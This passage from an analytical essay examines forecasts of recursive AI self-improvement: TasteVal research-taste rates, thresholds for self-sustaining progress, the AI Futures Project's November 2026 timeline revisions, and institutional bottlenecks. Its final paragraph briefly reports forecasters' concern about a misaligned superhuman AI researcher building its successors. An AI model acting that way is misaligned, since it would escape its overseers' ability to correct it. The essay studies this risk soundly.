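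Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. At TasteVal's rate of 4.6 points per doubling of taste, *m* is therefore about 1, while at 8 points it would be 0.56. If β is 0.7 and *m* is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, all later ones would in theory fit into the next 26 months. If *m* is 0.56 instead, each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, so progress slows.

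Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with the parameters Daniel Kokotajlo chose on August 16, 2026, changing only the rate at which taste improves.

| | Kokotajlo's rate (about 8 ECI points per doubling) | TasteVal's rate (4.6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

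Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median date moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, a large change for one parameter to cause.

But the 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so TasteVal doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's old value of 8. His guess also implied much faster doubling than TasteVal measured before December 2025, when a doubling took 15.7 points. A forecaster who used the whole period since 2023, or who expected a return to the earlier rate, could have forecast a later date than his.

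The dates also depend on the forecaster, since the same substitution with the parameters of one of Kokotajlo's colleagues would give different ones. Kokotajlo is the most bullish of the project's forecasters, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had only slightly shortened their forecasts that August.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the rate since GPT-5.2 continues throughout the forecast. They also assume that the parts of research taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast per ECI point. Finally, they assume that the rate they found on small tasks with one chip also holds in a frontier laboratory, though the level of the multiplier can differ there.

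A variant of the AI Futures Model gives an idea of how much the second assumption matters. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides research into three steps. Researchers find a promising result in small experiments, some share of the gain survives at full scale, and some share of that has real value. The last step depends on validity, ronbodkin's term for how well the laboratory's measurements track what the laboratory wants.

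Training a model to judge validity is hard because the answer arrives late and is difficult to measure. ronbodkin therefore assumes that, at the 2025 pace of progress, AI's taste for validity improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year, compared with 3 for its taste in what will work at scale. Under these assumptions, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of taste improve by 3 standard deviations a year, it arrives in June 2027.

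The 0.5 is assumed, not measured, so the later date is no better supported than the earlier one. But one unmeasured part of taste moves the forecast by 20 months, about as much as the TasteVal substitution does. Almost all of TasteVal's tasks belong to the first step, small experiments.

### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stopped growing. Such acceleration differs from what Clark means by full RSI, because a laboratory could hand all its research to AI and each improvement could still take longer than the last.

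Their condition multiplies the steps of a loop in which better models improve research, which in turn improves the next models:

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The unknown, ε, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154.

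At that threshold, a model that is one point better raises research effort by about 15%. This eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds one point to the next model. Above the threshold, each one-point gain adds more than one point to the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual value at about 0.09. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from AI in 2026, and the ECI had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Uplift in people's work also overstates the gain in total research effort, because experiments need chips too. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

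They left research taste for future work, and Jaffe and Sherburn add it. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point raises the effective amount of experiment compute by

$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} = 0.151$$

This is almost exactly the threshold, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. The rest of the gain has to come from AI researchers doing better work with the same inference compute, which is the computing used to run them. Cunningham and colleagues call the return to researcher quality γ. If γ is 0.2, one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 20% more AI researchers. With *E* as the share of spending on experiments and *K* as the share on running AI researchers, the condition becomes

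$$0.151\,E + \gamma K > 0.154$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3. The next table gives the lowest value that satisfies the condition for several ways of dividing the budget.

| People | Experiments | AI researchers | Lowest γ with TasteVal's taste gains | Lowest γ without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| None | 95% | 5% | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| One third | 20% | 47% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
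| One third | One third | One third | 0.31 | 0.46 |

In a fully automated laboratory, a γ of about 0.21 is enough for almost any division of the budget, and most of the estimated range is above 0.21. Without the taste gains, even the top of the range would be too low in all four cases.

The result is much weaker if people still receive a third of the spending. Progress then sustains itself only in the upper half of the range for γ, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Today's laboratories are probably in that position. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But the balance is shifting, and OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by AI for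 internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. The estimate of γ comes from 2023 research on trading training compute for inference compute. A better model may need fewer attempts partly because it chooses them better. If so, the formula counts some of the improvement twice.

Both 0.151 and 0.154 are rough estimates, so their near-match shouldn't inspire much confidence. The interval around the 4.6 points gives a range of 0.079 to 0.224 for the first. The second, the threshold, depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If research effort is still tripling each year, the tenfold estimate would lower the threshold to 0.073, and even their original 0.09 would exceed it. If research effort is now growing faster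 than that, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the threshold would be higher.

Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration lasted either. AI may improve only some parts of model training, and the parts it can't improve would then take up most of the cost. Some algorithms can also be improved only so far. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, than in AI's general usefulness.

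### From eight tasks to full self-improvement in 2027

These calculations provide little evidence about whether Clark's date is right, because they concern what would follow automation rather than when full automation will happen. The AI Futures Model needs a value for taste mainly for the period after AI has automated coding, and the calculation with Cunningham and colleagues' model assumes that AI already directs every experiment.

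The growth rate does affect the date, however. Suppose that every model's compute multiplier is only a twentieth as large in real research as on TasteVal. Opus 5.5's would be 0.115, and it would need a little over three doublings to match the best experts. Models would reach that level in July 2027 at one doubling every three months, but not until 2030 at the earlier rate of one every 14 months. If growth is fast enough, even a large gap between the test and real research delays automation by only a few months, provided that the gap doesn't widen.

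For full RSI to arrive in 2027, several other things have to hold as well.

| What has to hold | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models keep improving quickly on tasks like TasteVal's | Good up to September 2026, with no results since |
| The improvement carries over to experiments at a frontier laboratory | Very little |
| Models become good enough at choosing problems | Mostly unfavourable |
| AI takes over the rest of the research work | Strong for coding, weak for the most important parts of model training |
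| Chips and data don't hold progress back | METR found no obvious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis |
| Companies and governments allow it | Depends on decisions nobody has made yet |

The trend can't continue for long in its present form. By the end of 2027 it would reach a compute multiplier of about 60, so a model would match the experts' 40-hour results in 40 minutes. That is less than the 1.7 hours or so of chip time that one experiment by Opus 5.5 now takes on average. Models would therefore have to make most of their further progress by scoring well above the experts, where recombining known methods may no longer be enough. But full RSI might not require a multiplier anywhere near 60, so this is a weak argument against Clark's date.

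The evidence on choosing problems counts more against him. In tests by Hall and Myers and by Zhong and colleagues, most models were worse than people at choosing problems. Neither test covers problem choice inside an AI company, whose best internal model could be much better. But no test has found this ability doubling every few months. Hall and Myers describe the TasteVal result as growth in AI's "ability to self-direct research", which is much broader than what TasteVal measured.

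The most direct evidence about the rest of the work is Anthropic's record of how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This supports Clark's date without relying on TasteVal. However, Anthropic's own models estimated the share that Todd extrapolates, and the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

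Political obstacles have already appeared. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In November, California's governor proposed a cap on self-improving AI, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

All six conditions have to hold together. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be 26%, close to the 30% that Clark gave for 2027 in May. They aren't independent, because a much better model would help with most of them at once, so the joint chance would be higher than 26%. In October, Clark claimed only that 2027 had become more likely. The TasteVal trend can justify that claim, because fast growth in judgment about experiments removes one reason to expect a delay, but it isn't enough to justify confidence in 2027.

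### The November forecasts

On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. This is close to the event Clark had in mind. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

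They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Way Into AI reports that the individual authors' dates for AI that beats top experts now range from September 2027 to September 2028.

Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment of Anthropic the "single biggest source" of the change in their views. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

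| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolating research taste at the recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
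| Extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues don't mention TasteVal in their summary of these methods, although three of them had helped to design it. Even their extrapolation of research taste relies on how fast AI has recently progressed overall. In the median simulation that matches METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 equaled a median researcher's. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5, released that month, ranked ahead of the best experts. So the simulations fit METR's findings without AI having as much research taste as it shows on TasteVal's small tasks.

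The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, including the guess about AI's share of the acceleration. If that share is less than half, as Tadepalli argued, the 1.7 figure falls below about 1.4. The February date also moves later when the simulations have to match a smaller AI speed-up in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most simulations that match only November.

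Other forecasters changed their minds after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that there are many sceptics. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly, because he had already expected a large acceleration.

Clark made his forecast more than three weeks before METR published its assessment. The later evidence makes his date more plausible, but for reasons mostly unrelated to the three-month doubling.

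### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published a very different outlook on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make it one of the lab's subjects. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than progress in its capabilities does.

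Kapoor and colleagues set out their position on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's transformative potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously. They place many AI company leaders high on the first axis and low on the second, because those leaders expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both. They favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and consider aligning AI with human aims only one of many defences.

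Kapoor and colleagues' argument is a much stronger objection to forecasts of AI's effects on the world than to Clark's date for full RSI. Full RSI could happen inside a single company, which can reorganise its own research far faster than a country can reorganise its hospitals or courts. Human review and large training runs would still take time, but they mostly discuss obstacles that come after the research is done.

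They do see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which bears directly on TasteVal. If the gap is growing in AI research as well, the TasteVal rate doesn't apply in the laboratory, and both of Jaffe and Sherburn's calculations give dates or thresholds too favourable to rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities allows for the same outcome, with algorithms improving ever faster while most of the economy changes slowly.

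In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, the consultant Neely (2026) agrees with Kapoor and colleagues and applies their argument to ordinary companies. He thinks approval chains and procurement rules now limit AI in these companies more than its abilities do. He uses their example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. He also raises the objection that organisations which change their rules quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept. He answers that AI tools will arrive anyway, and that people will then use them according to old habits.

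The slow pace of institutions would probably not reassure Lifland and colleagues. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. That danger would arise inside the laboratory, before hospitals or courts had to adapt. They therefore want the industry to pause or slow frontier development and governments to follow with an international agreement.
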